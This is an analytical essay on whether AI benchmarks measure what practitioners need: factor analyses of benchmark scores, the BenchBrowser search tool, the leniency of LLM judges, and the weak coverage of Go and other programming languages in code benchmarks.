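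Krakauer also used four benchmarks to study models from separate periods. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the following six months, and for 64% among four released after that. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, which improved more on some kinds of problem than on others.

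That explanation is plausible, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it. With only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a leading factor of about 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few data to confirm a change. In a single analysis of all 22 models from the different periods, the factor accounts for 93%, which again suggests that mixing old and new models can contribute a lot to this share.

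Model size may be another part of the explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to stand in for size, since larger models tended to do better across benchmarks. Kearns therefore built a statistical model that separates size from more specific capabilities. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that doesn't separate them. The dominant factor is a sensible guide to whether a small or a large model will be better at Go, but it helps much less in choosing between two models of about the same size.

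### What a factor cannot show about skills outside it

A factor summarises the benchmarks used to compute it, so adding a new kind of task can reveal differences that the old set could not show. The tasks in the published analyses were not chosen to represent all the work people do. Haznitrama and colleagues selected well-known benchmarks that had results for more than 100 models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful tasks.

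Models' average scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' three tests correlated strongly, at 0.86, with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with those benchmark averages at only 0.09. With about ten models, the true correlation for the picture version could be anything from moderately negative to fairly strong. The result is a reason to test visual puzzles separately, but it doesn't prove that they require an unrelated ability.

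A wider range of tasks can also produce more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with eight factors, including comprehension of long documents, exactness and social judgement. Two models with almost identical ratings from human voters, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles on the eight factors, so one overall rating can hide differences that matter for a particular use. These results don't rule out a strong general ability, because the method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and can spread a common factor across them.

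Task names were a poor guide to which tasks grouped together. Maimon and colleagues found that two datasets testing whether one sentence follows from another belonged to different factors. A test of symbolic arithmetic shared a factor with one on summarising text, perhaps because both require exactness. In Krakauer's data, once the general factor was removed, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, while school mathematics grouped with coding. So a practitioner cannot assume that a mathematics score predicts performance on an untested kind of mathematics.

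Krakauer also found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations after this step, but the step itself tends to produce negative correlations. After the shared part of the five scores is removed, the remainders add up to almost zero for each model, so if some are positive, others must be negative. This alone would make the correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore not evidence that getting better at one skill makes a model worse at another.

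Specialised and general scores also differ among current models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch AI's index, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A software team that used the overall ranking would pick the model with the lower software score. Both leads are small compared with the usual uncertainty in the index, so neither is secure.

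A second index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds some support for the software result but contradicts the overall one. Fable 5.1 leads by 70 to 67 on coding and by five points on the general index. A general score depends on what its makers include, so two organisations can agree about which model is better at software and still disagree about which is better overall.

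Even under a narrower label, two benchmarks can rank models differently. Anthropic's product page lists two benchmarks under "agentic coding", meaning coding tasks in which the model takes actions such as running programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 45.5% to 42.8% on one and loses by 62.3% to 65.5% on the other. These differences may be noise. If they are real, a software team would have to look at the tasks to decide which result applies to its work.

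### Research mathematics and paid work

The gap between a tested skill and a broader use can be very large even for the strongest models. Tier 4 is the hardest of FrontierMath's four numbered levels. Most of the people who write its problems are mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spend some weeks on a small research project and turn the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, as henry reports, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised set of 43 problems.

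The Remote Labor Index instead gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8% on it, according to the table on Anthropic's product page. Someone who inferred from the mathematics score that the model could do nearly any intellectual job would have overestimated its success on these projects by about 77 percentage points.

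The two scores measure different abilities, and they differ partly because of how the tests work. A mathematics problem has a single answer, while a freelance project may fail because one part falls short of professional quality. The index therefore tests reliability over a long piece of work, among other things, which Tier 4 largely does not. The contrast shows that models can't be expected to score at the same level on both tests, but it doesn't show whether the models that are better at mathematics are also better at freelance work.

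OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state-of-the-art on professional work. This claim only ranks it against other models, and could be true of a model that completes a fifth of the projects in the index. A practitioner who needs work of a certain standard also has to ask whether the model meets it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

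Performance varies widely even within mathematics. In September 2026, the same GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, where a model must produce a complete, computer-checked proof for a question that mathematicians had not resolved. These problems are also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring a proof. But it does show that a nearly perfect score on "research mathematics" can leave much of what researchers do untested.

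These gaps can also shrink quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the freelance benchmark, reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, more than double the 17.9% of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Over the same upgrade, the score on a benchmark of ordinary computer use rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. Someone who used the computer-use score to predict success on freelance projects would have overestimated it by 66 percentage points for the older version and 48 for the newer one. An estimate of how far a benchmark overstates a model's usefulness may therefore be out of date by the next release.

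## How can searching benchmark items show what they cover?

BenchBrowser, a search tool Diddee and colleagues published in March 2026, lets practitioners check what benchmarks test without reading every item. A practitioner types in a use case, such as "writing server code in Go", and the tool returns the benchmark items that seem most relevant. If these are mostly Go problems, the practitioner can read them and decide whether they resemble their own work. If few or none involve Go, the benchmarks may have a gap there.

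### From a use case to a list of items

BenchBrowser searches about 70,000 items from 20 benchmark suites. The suites include GSM8K, WinoGrande, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), HumanEval (Python programming problems) and several tests of instruction following. The published list contains no agent benchmarks, so a search can't show what those cover.

The tool first turns the use case into one or more anchors, the texts it compares with the stored items. Diddee and colleagues tried four kinds of anchor. The examples in this table are made up, but they follow the instructions in their paper.

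| Kind of anchor | Example for the Go team |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Writing server code in Go |
| Rephrasing | Go programming; web server development; handling many requests at once |
| Shorthand label | coding & go_language & web_server |
| Invented items | "Write a Go function that fetches several web pages at the same time."; "Which Go keyword starts a function running alongside the rest of the program?"; "True or false: a Go function can return two values." |

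For each use case, a language model writes three rephrasings and three invented items. The invented items are one or two lines long, may differ in format, and don't include answers.

Shorthand labels take more preparation, because the stored items need labels too. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled 5,000 items with a main skill and up to three distinctive features. Half of these items were typical of their group and half were unusual. Diddee and colleagues then trained an even smaller model on these labels and used it to label the whole collection. For example, the label for a question about who invaded Europe from Mongolia was "factual_recall & historical_figures & mongols".

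The next step uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the Go team's anchor becomes (0.8, 0.6), a Python exercise (0.6, 0.8) and a question about haiku (−0.6, 0.8). A common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products:

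anchor and Python exercise: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

anchor and haiku question: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

Nearest-neighbour search returns the stored items most similar to the anchor. It always returns something, so if the collection has no Go problems, the team will probably get Python exercises instead.

An LLM judge is supposed to deal with this. It reads each candidate item alongside the use case and rates it as relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant, and the tool removes the clear misfits. The judge is instructed to consider whether the item requires knowledge that the user needs, whether its skills would transfer to the user's task, and whether a good answer would increase confidence in the model. The Go team doesn't know whether a model's skill in Python transfers to Go, and a judge that assumes it does may keep the Python exercises.

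The whole process is quick. In 210 requests to the public version of the tool, the median search took about 4.5 seconds.

### Precision and recall

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items in the collection that appear in the first k results. Suppose a collection contains ten Go problems and the first five results include four of them. Precision at 5 is 4/5 = 0.8, and recall at 5 is 4/10 = 0.4. The Go team could calculate precision by reading the five results, but it would need to know about the six problems the search missed to calculate recall.

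Diddee and colleagues measured precision on three main sets of use cases, with GPT-5 mini grading the results. The first set has 58 topics, drawn from MMLU's subjects and a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The other two are 50 skills, such as critical thinking, and 50 applications, such as fixing printer errors. Claude wrote both lists, starting from categories in a study of what people use Claude for. The table compares invented items with an ordinary keyword search, which matches shared words.

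| Use cases | Precision at 20, invented items | Precision at 20, keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.890 | 0.529 |
| Skills | 0.837 | 0.654 |
| Applications | 0.560 | 0.320 |

Invented items were also the best of the four kinds of anchor overall, probably because they have the same form as the texts in the collection. Benchmark items are questions or instructions, not job descriptions like "Writing server code in Go", and they often don't name the skill they test. For example, a statement about the Big Dipper can test knowledge of stargazing without containing the word "stargazing". Varying the format also makes it likely that at least one of the three anchors resembles a multiple-choice question and another an open task.

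The advantage of the invented items over the original wording was smallest on applications. Diddee and colleagues take this as a sign that no single way of rewriting suits every use case. An application such as studying for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, combines several skills and a particular setting, and existing benchmarks may have few items that match the combination.

These precision figures overstate how relevant the results are, because a partially relevant item counts as a full hit. Twenty Python exercises could get a perfect score for the Go team if the judge considered each one partially relevant. The grading instructions also list the same three considerations as the instructions for removing misfits, so a model that wrongly keeps an item when removing misfits may well grade it as relevant too. Even if all twenty results are relevant, they may be near-copies of one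 another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that models' answers to individual items can help identify redundant ones.

Search precision depended heavily on the embedding model. When Diddee and colleagues searched for the topics in their original wording, precision at 20 ranged from 0.208 with the weakest model to 0.694 with the one they adopted. Someone using the weakest model might have concluded that benchmarks neglect these topics, even though every topic came from a benchmark in the collection.

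### What an empty result shows

A team that only wants a few dozen good Go problems for testing can accept low recall, because it doesn't matter if the search overlooks a hundred others. But claiming that a collection has no Go problems requires high recall, because a search that misses most of them could also return nothing.

With invented items as anchors, BenchBrowser's recall on the topics was 0.423, so it missed more than half of the relevant items. An item counted as relevant to a topic if it was in the corresponding MMLU subject or BIG-bench task. Some results counted as wrong may still have been relevant, since a biology question can appear in a medical test. The recall figure must come from longer lists of results or from reduced sets of items, because 20 results cannot contain 42.3% of a set with more than 47 items, and MMLU's subject tests are larger than that.

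Suppose the search has a 42.3% chance of finding each relevant item, independently of the others. If the collection has two Go problems, the search will miss both a third of the time (0.577² ≈ 0.33). If it has ten, the search will miss all of them less than once in 200 tries. An empty result would then be good evidence that the collection doesn't have many Go problems, but poor evidence that it has none. In practice, the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because similar items have similar embeddings and the search is likely to miss them together.

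Rewording the query doesn't always help. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, describes stored texts whose embeddings are not the nearest neighbour of any possible query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. If each text has one embedding of a fixed length, queries can produce only a limited number of different sets of top results. Even leading embedding models failed on a simple dataset that Weller and colleagues built to exploit this limit. Neither source examined BenchBrowser, so it is unclear how many of its benchmark items no query would retrieve. The Go team could reduce the risk of missing items by also searching for words that only Go programmers use, such as "goroutine".

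For skills and applications, nobody knows the recall, because no one has listed all the relevant items. Diddee and colleagues instead took up to 80 results from each search method, pooled the ones the judge considered relevant, and checked how much of the pool each method found. Invented items did best here too. But the pool leaves out any relevant items that every method missed, and those items matter most to a claim that benchmarks don't cover a skill or application.

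### How people's ratings compared with the judge's

Because an LLM judge produced the precision scores, Diddee and colleagues also asked ten people to rate results for 71 use cases, collecting 4,260 judgments. The use cases included topics, skills and applications, as well as some suggested by graduate students in AI and others that already have a dedicated test, such as estimating the carbohydrates in a meal. The table gives average relevance, counting a relevant item as 1, a partially relevant one as 0.5 and an irrelevant one as 0. The last column shows how closely people and the judge agreed on which results were more relevant, where 1 means they ranked the results in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

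| Use cases | People | Judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Applications | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Suggested by students | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| With a dedicated test | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

In three of the five groups, the averages differ by no more than 0.04. The correlations are weak to moderate, though the one for topics could hardly have been high because people considered nearly every result relevant. For 1,800 of the judgments, Diddee and colleagues picked the cases with the highest precision according to the judge, to see if people would confirm it. This narrows the range of scores further, which tends to lower the correlations.

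The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement among the raters was between 0.10 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One pair disagreed about whether a request in Spanish to find an antiderivative was relevant to learning differential equations. One rater thought it was, because solving such equations requires antiderivatives, while the other objected that the item tested translation and a different part of mathematics. All ten raters had worked on at least one language-processing project, but they were not necessarily experts in other subjects, such as biomedical research. They may also have rushed. Each received a food order worth up to $20 for about an hour of participation, and if they finished in that hour, they averaged about eight seconds per judgment.

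Most disagreements, both among people and between people and the judge, were about whether an item was relevant or only partially relevant. Diddee and colleagues see this as a difference in strictness rather than in what people understood by relevance. The distinction between relevant and partially relevant may not matter much for a broad topic such as biology, but for the Go team it could separate a Go problem from a Python exercise.

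The judge was most lenient on use cases with a dedicated test, where people rated relevance at 0.58 and the judge rated it at 0.88. Diddee and colleagues attribute this to six abstract use cases where the two ratings differed by 0.40 to 0.75. The largest difference was for "identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items", a short description of a BIG-bench task that involves finding what seemingly unrelated things have in common. People without the full context interpreted the description narrowly and rejected items that the task's designers might have accepted.

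These six use cases cannot explain the whole difference. An average gap of 0.30 over 19 use cases adds up to 5.7, and six gaps of at most 0.75 account for at most 4.5. The judge must therefore have been more generous than people on the other 13 as well, by at least 0.09 on average. Part of the remainder may come from how Diddee and colleagues chose the results. They tried five wordings of each use case and showed people the results for one that had scored well with the judge, which favours wordings the judge happened to score too generously.

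A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly agreed with GPT-5 mini about which items were more relevant (correlation 0.63), but it labelled about 49% of them relevant, compared with GPT-5 mini's 57%. The choice of judge therefore affects how many results count as relevant more than it affects their order. Even where the two models agree, both may be labelling too many items relevant.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on document search. In earlier large-scale comparisons, labels from language models ranked search systems much as reference labels did when averaged over many topics, but less reliably on individual topics. This is reassuring about BenchBrowser's average scores, but less so for a team with only one use case.

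### How a lenient judge hides a gap

Suppose a search for Go problems returns only Python exercises. A strict judge would reject them all, making the gap obvious, but a lenient judge would accept some, making Go appear partly covered.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Their paper is about judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the same arithmetic applies to relevance. Let θ be the true share of relevant items, s the chance that the judge accepts a relevant item, and f the chance that it accepts an irrelevant one. On average,

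reported share = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge accepts 90% of what it should and 30% of what it shouldn't.

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

A facet with no relevant items appears to be 30% covered. The difference between the best and worst possible facet scores also shrinks, from 100 points to 60. Lenient judging therefore inflates low scores the most, and those are the scores practitioners need to spot gaps.

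If s and f are known, anyone can reverse the calculation:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

A reported 36% then becomes (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 10%. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of items that the judge has also rated. For a judge with these error rates and a reported share of 30%, Lee and colleagues found that about 200 labelled items narrow the margin of error to a range of ten percentage points. The correction works only if the judge makes each kind of mistake as often on the Go team's results as on the labelled sample, and it might not, because a judge might well be more lenient about programming languages than about poetry.

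Some judges are much more lenient than the one in this example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with these error rates would label more than 75% of the items relevant in a list where none were. BenchBrowser's judge can hardly be that lenient, since it labelled only about 57% of all items relevant. Combining the 14 models' judgments still missed most of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of it, and a rule that rejected feedback when at least four models did caught 30.9%.

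Rating search results is closer to what BenchBrowser's judge does. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with trained human assessors who had rated text passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. Depending on the model and dataset, the models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors did and only 5% to 12% lower. When the models chose only between relevant and not relevant, the share of inflated ratings fell to between 19% and 45%. The models' confidence was about as high for wrong ratings as for right ones, so it didn't help identify the mistakes.

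Shared words could also lead the models to misjudge relevance. Yu and colleagues put the query "do goldfish grow" at the start of passages unrelated to it. Google's Gemma 3 4B then rated most of these passages perfectly relevant, while two of the other models mostly avoided this error. "Go" is an especially risky query because it is such a common English word. Larger and newer judges may make this error less often, but a practitioner would have to check that with human labels.

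The mistakes are often about details. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) compared a language model's ratings of 4,412 query-document pairs with human ratings. The ratings differed by at least two levels in 1,009 cases, and the model was too lenient in 92.2% of these. Many of the irrelevant documents it overrated were on the right topic but left out important details of the query. Similarly, a Python exercise is about programming but is in the wrong language for the Go team.

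### Searching descriptions and writing new items

Before BenchBrowser, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searches individual items. Their tool, described in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pools items from several collections so that a biochemist, for example, can type "antibodies" and see which models did best on the matching questions. Like BenchBrowser, it uses embeddings and nearest neighbours. When people checked its results for 40 concepts, its mean average precision, a score that rewards putting relevant items near the top, was 0.85 out of 1. But the tool was built to rank models, which requires enough good items, not all of them, so the score doesn't show how far a user could trust an empty result.

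Another approach is to search descriptions of benchmarks. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 273 software benchmarks and presents BenchScout, a search tool that compares embeddings of the benchmarks' papers and documentation. Users can also filter by programming language or task. In a study, 22 participants rated BenchScout 4.5 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.0 for effectiveness in finding benchmarks. The study did not measure how often the tool found the right benchmark.

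Description search covers more benchmarks than item search. Koohestani and colleagues' catalogue includes CrossCodeBench, which lists Go among its twelve languages and is not on BenchBrowser's published list. A Go team that relied on BenchBrowser alone might conclude that no benchmark tests Go, when the tool can only show that its own collection lacks Go problems. But a description that mentions Go doesn't show how many items use it or what they require. The team could use BenchScout to find candidate benchmarks and then search or read their items.

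A team that finds too few Go problems can also have a language model write new ones. The new problems may fill the gap, but they don't show what existing scores were based on. Diddee and colleagues chose to search existing items partly because people had already checked them, while a model can introduce flaws into the tests it generates.

Generated items therefore need checking, and *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes one procedure for automatically built benchmarks. Two people independently assess 50 items from each benchmark, and an item fails if either of them rejects it. An item counts as relevant only if at least one step in a reasonable solution requires the skill the user asked for. Reviewers also verify the answer key for every item, with help from an OpenAI model. The relevance rule would be useful for search results too. It is stricter than asking whether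 skills might transfer, and it would exclude the Python exercises, which a programmer can solve without knowing Go.

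## Which skills did the search find poorly tested, and how reliable are the figures?

Diddee and colleagues used BenchBrowser to look for gaps within 20 broad skills. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the skills and write six variants of each, meant to differ in only one respect, such as the programming language in "write a function in Python". They then searched for every variant and recorded the share of retrieved items that the LLM judge rated fully rather than partly relevant. They treat a large difference between a skill's variants as a sign of low content validity.

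The table gives all six programming languages, and the highest and lowest variant for four other skills.

| Skill | Share of retrieved items rated relevant |
|---|---|
| Writing a function | Python 0.867, C++ 0.741, Rust 0.478, JavaScript 0.346, Java 0.286, Go 0.100 |
| Debugging | Syntax errors 0.867, memory leaks 0.269 |
| Translating a text | Into Chinese 0.600, into Arabic 0.276 |
| Writing an email | Follow-up 0.880, thank-you 0.391 |
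| Planning a trip | Several cities 0.733, weekend only 0.227 |

Go has the lowest value of any variant in the published results, just below workouts for flexibility at 0.111. (Those results cover 21 skills, not 20, and four of them have only four or five variants.)

### A share of a short list

A value of 0.100 means that the judge accepted a tenth of the items on one short list of search results, not that a tenth of the programming items are in Go. A facet with 30 good items in the database can therefore score as well as one with 3,000. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems, as Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-LCB*. They would make up about 0.2% of BenchBrowser's database, but could fill a list of 30 Python results five times.

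The tool also removes clear misfits before the share is calculated. If a search returned 30 items and the tool removed 28, the remaining two could produce a perfect score. "Summarize as a legal memo" scored 1.000, although no benchmark on the published list is devoted to legal memos. That score could come from thirty good items or just one, so high values need checking as much as low ones.

Diddee and colleagues print shares rather than counts, but the approximate length of the lists can be worked out from most of the shares. For C++, 0.741 is 20 out of 27, and no other list length up to 30 gives the same three decimals. Rust's 0.478 is 11 out of 23 and JavaScript's 0.346 is 9 out of 26. The shares for the other three languages fit lists of 28 or 30 items, but also shorter ones. The lists for programming languages therefore probably held about 23 to 30 items each. Lists for some other skills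 were shorter. For example, the share for planning a fundraising gala, 0.412, fits 7 out of 17.

With lists this short, small differences mean little. If Java's value is 8 out of 28, its 95% interval runs from 15% to 47%. JavaScript's, at 9 out of 26, runs from 19% to 54%, so the data don't show a clear difference between the two. Go (3 out of 30, or 4% to 26%) is clearly below Python, whose interval is 70% to 95%, but not clearly below Java. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat the items as independent draws, while the items actually come from the top of a ranked list and may include near-copies.

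Comparing the highest of six values with the lowest exaggerates the contrast further. If all six variants of a skill had a true share of 0.5 and lists of 27 items, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 0.24 on average, and by more than 0.39 about one time in twenty. In creative writing, the difference of 0.242 between fantasy stories (0.759) and historical fiction (0.517) is about what chance alone would produce, although Diddee and colleagues present it as an example of a sharp drop. Chance would also produce a gap as large as the one between Chinese and Arabic somewhat more than one time in ten.

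The differences for programming languages (0.767) and debugging (0.598) are far too large for that explanation. Eight of the 21 skills, including emails and trips, have a spread above 0.4. So the experiment found real differences in what the search returns, but in fewer skills than the published chart of highs and lows suggests.

### Why a value can be low

Go's score of 0.100 indicates a benchmark gap only if the collection contains hardly any Go problems. The score could also be low because the search failed to find the Go problems that were there, or because the judge rejected problems that a Go programmer would have accepted.

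Reading the rejected items would largely settle the question. If they are Go problems, the judge was too strict. If they are Python exercises, the judge was right to reject them, but the search may still have missed some Go problems.

Strictness seems the least likely cause, since the judge was more lenient than people when both rated results for skills. But leniency may have raised some of the other values. HumanEval is the only benchmark on the published list devoted to programming, and it is entirely in Python. The 20 or so items the judge accepted for C++ must have come from somewhere else, such as the general instruction-following collections, unless the judge wrongly accepted Python exercises. If it did so for C++ but not for Go, part of the difference between those two languages does not reflect coverage. The measure is sensitive to such errors because it depends on the line between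 full and partial relevance, where the judge and people disagreed most.

Diddee and colleagues checked whether the search method itself had produced the pattern. They had made sure that each variant contained a distinctive keyword, and they repeated the experiment with a search that returned only items containing that word. The same variants were, overall, well or poorly represented, so a quirk of the embeddings is unlikely to explain the pattern.

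The keyword search can't find items that test a facet without naming it. A Go problem may be a few lines of Go code that don't mention the language, and a memory-leak problem may show a program that never frees its memory. Embeddings might miss such items too. The keyword search results also went through the same relevance filter, so the filter's mistakes could affect both experiments.

The keyword check is weakest for Go. Because "go" is also a common verb, a search for it can return many irrelevant sentences, so the share of relevant results could be low even if the collection had plenty of Go problems. The list of benchmarks is better evidence. HumanEval is the only programming benchmark on it, so a shortage of Go problems is to be expected.

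### Who chose the facets and the benchmarks

Claude's variants don't always differ in only one respect. The trips were supposed to vary by destination, but they include "under budget cap" and "weekend trip only". The product reviews were supposed to vary by sentiment, but two of the four are "detailed" and "brief". The programming languages leave out TypeScript and C#, so the table has no figures for a team that works in either. The figures also don't reflect how much each variant matters to a particular user. A hospital that needs Arabic translations and never writes historical novels would want to give those two variants very different weights.

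Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice of facets may be biased. They intend the results to help identify disparities worth inspecting, not to determine which facets deserve more items.

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. The paper mentions 20 suites, but its main table lists 19, none of which tests agents. Judging by the papers it cites for them, 14 of the 19 date from 2022 or earlier and none from after 2024.

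Surveys of a wider range of benchmarks confirm that Python is the most used language, but not the order of the others. In *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and counted 409 that use Python, 229 Java and 160 C++. (They give the Python share as 71.5%, which fits a total of 572, but 409 out of 672 is 61%.) A smaller survey, *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (2025), also put Python first, with 103 benchmarks, followed by Java (65) and C and C++ combined (60).

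Java is therefore the second most common language in code benchmarks, yet it scored lower than Rust in BenchBrowser. Its score of 0.286 reflects a shortage of Java tests in one collection of mostly general benchmarks. A Java team that applied that score to the whole field would write tests that already exist.

### Newer benchmarks for Go, Java and Rust

Programming benchmarks have changed a great deal since HumanEval. Cao and colleagues counted 27 new benchmarks using Rust in 2024 and 29 in 2025, after only a few in the years before. Many newer benchmarks also give an agent a real software project and a reported problem, called an issue, and ask it to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Early benchmarks of this kind were almost exclusively in Python, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), but several now cover the languages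 that BenchBrowser found wanting:

- *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 issues from 39 projects in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++.
- SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, by the count in *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026).
- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, including 42 in Go, 43 in Java and 43 in Rust, as *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports.
- *SWE-Nexus* (2026), from October, covers Go, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Kotlin.

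A Go team can therefore find Go problems without writing its own. It can also find out whether Python scores would have misled it.

The cleanest evidence comes from Ivanova and colleagues, who gave 24 models the same programming-contest problems in 12 languages. Because the problems are identical, a difference in results between languages can't be due to one language having harder problems. The table shows the average share of problems that the three best models solved at the first attempt. The last column is calculated for the hypothetical team that does 30% of its work in Python and 70% in Go.

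| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Go | Team's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 47.7% | 56.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 63.1% | 55.0% | 58.4% |

A team that looked only at Python scores would pick Qwen3, overestimate its success rate by 12 points, and get a model that is 8 points worse for its work than GPT-OSS. A Java team could rely on the Python scores of these three models, which are all within two points of their Java scores.

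Other models were also weak in Go. The 15 configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting) with the highest averages all did worse in Go than in Python, by 1 to 21 points and by 12 on average. These are open models from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The problems also require only a program that reads input and prints an answer, so they don't test how well a model writes a server that handles many simultaneous requests.

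Tests on real projects include more recent models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models on 350 issues in eight language groups, and every model did worst in Go. GPT 5.5 solved 62% of the Go issues, 78% of the Python ones and 93% of the Rust ones. On a separate set with 60 tasks per language, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 15% in Go (95% interval 7% to 23%) and 36% in Python (24% to 48%). In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where models write tests that reproduce a reported bug, each of the 12 combinations of model and method scored below its overall average in Go and above it in Python.

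Some of these benchmarks share tasks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Zheng and colleagues took their 42 Go issues from SWE-bench Multilingual, and on the same benchmark *SWE-Trail* also reports its lowest success rate in Go. If those issues happen to be hard, both results will make Go look hard. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which uses different projects, most models did better in Go and Python than in the other languages. The low Go scores on real projects may therefore partly reflect the choice of projects. Most models still show a gap on the contest problems, which don't have this weakness.

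Small samples limit what a team can learn from the new items. GPT 5.5 solved 26 of 42 Go issues, or 62%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Claude Opus 4.7 also solved 26, so the result doesn't help a Go team choose between them. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale code restructuring, reports that GPT-5.2 has the highest overall score but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads in Rust, 63.6% to 54.5%. Both Rust figures are consistent with a set of 11 tasks, in which case the lead is a single task.

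The new benchmarks also cover some facets other than the programming language. Debugging a performance issue scored 0.357 in BenchBrowser, and *PerfCodeBench* (2026) now tests whether models can make code run faster. But C++ accounts for 59% of its tasks, while C, Go, Java, Python and CUDA (used for programming graphics chips) share the rest. The new coding benchmarks don't test writing thank-you emails or planning weekend trips.

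A language label on a new benchmark still needs checking, because models may not have to write in that language. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs that people originally wrote in C, C++, Go or Rust. Models passed an average of 38% of the tests for the Go programs, compared with 28% for the C and C++ programs. But they can choose which language to write in, and they chose Python in 36% of all runs, so a model could rebuild a Go program without writing any Go.

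## If relevant items exist, do they measure what the user needs?

Two sets of items on the same topic can lead a practitioner to choose different models. Diddee and colleagues checked for this in use cases that already have a dedicated test, such as answering questions about the Hindu religion. They ranked eight models on each dedicated test and again on the items BenchBrowser had retrieved for that use case. If being on topic were enough for items to measure what the user needs, the two rankings would differ only by chance.

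### Ranking the same models twice

The eight models were all small and open, and included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. To compare the rankings, Diddee and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of models. Eight models make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The two rankings either put a pair in the same order or reverse it, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

If the two rankings order 7 of the 28 pairs differently, tau is (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.5. For a quarter of the pairs, someone choosing between the two models would get a different answer from each test. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 if they order half the pairs differently. Chance has a large effect with so few models. Two unrelated rankings of eight models have a tau of 0.5 or more about one time in twenty.

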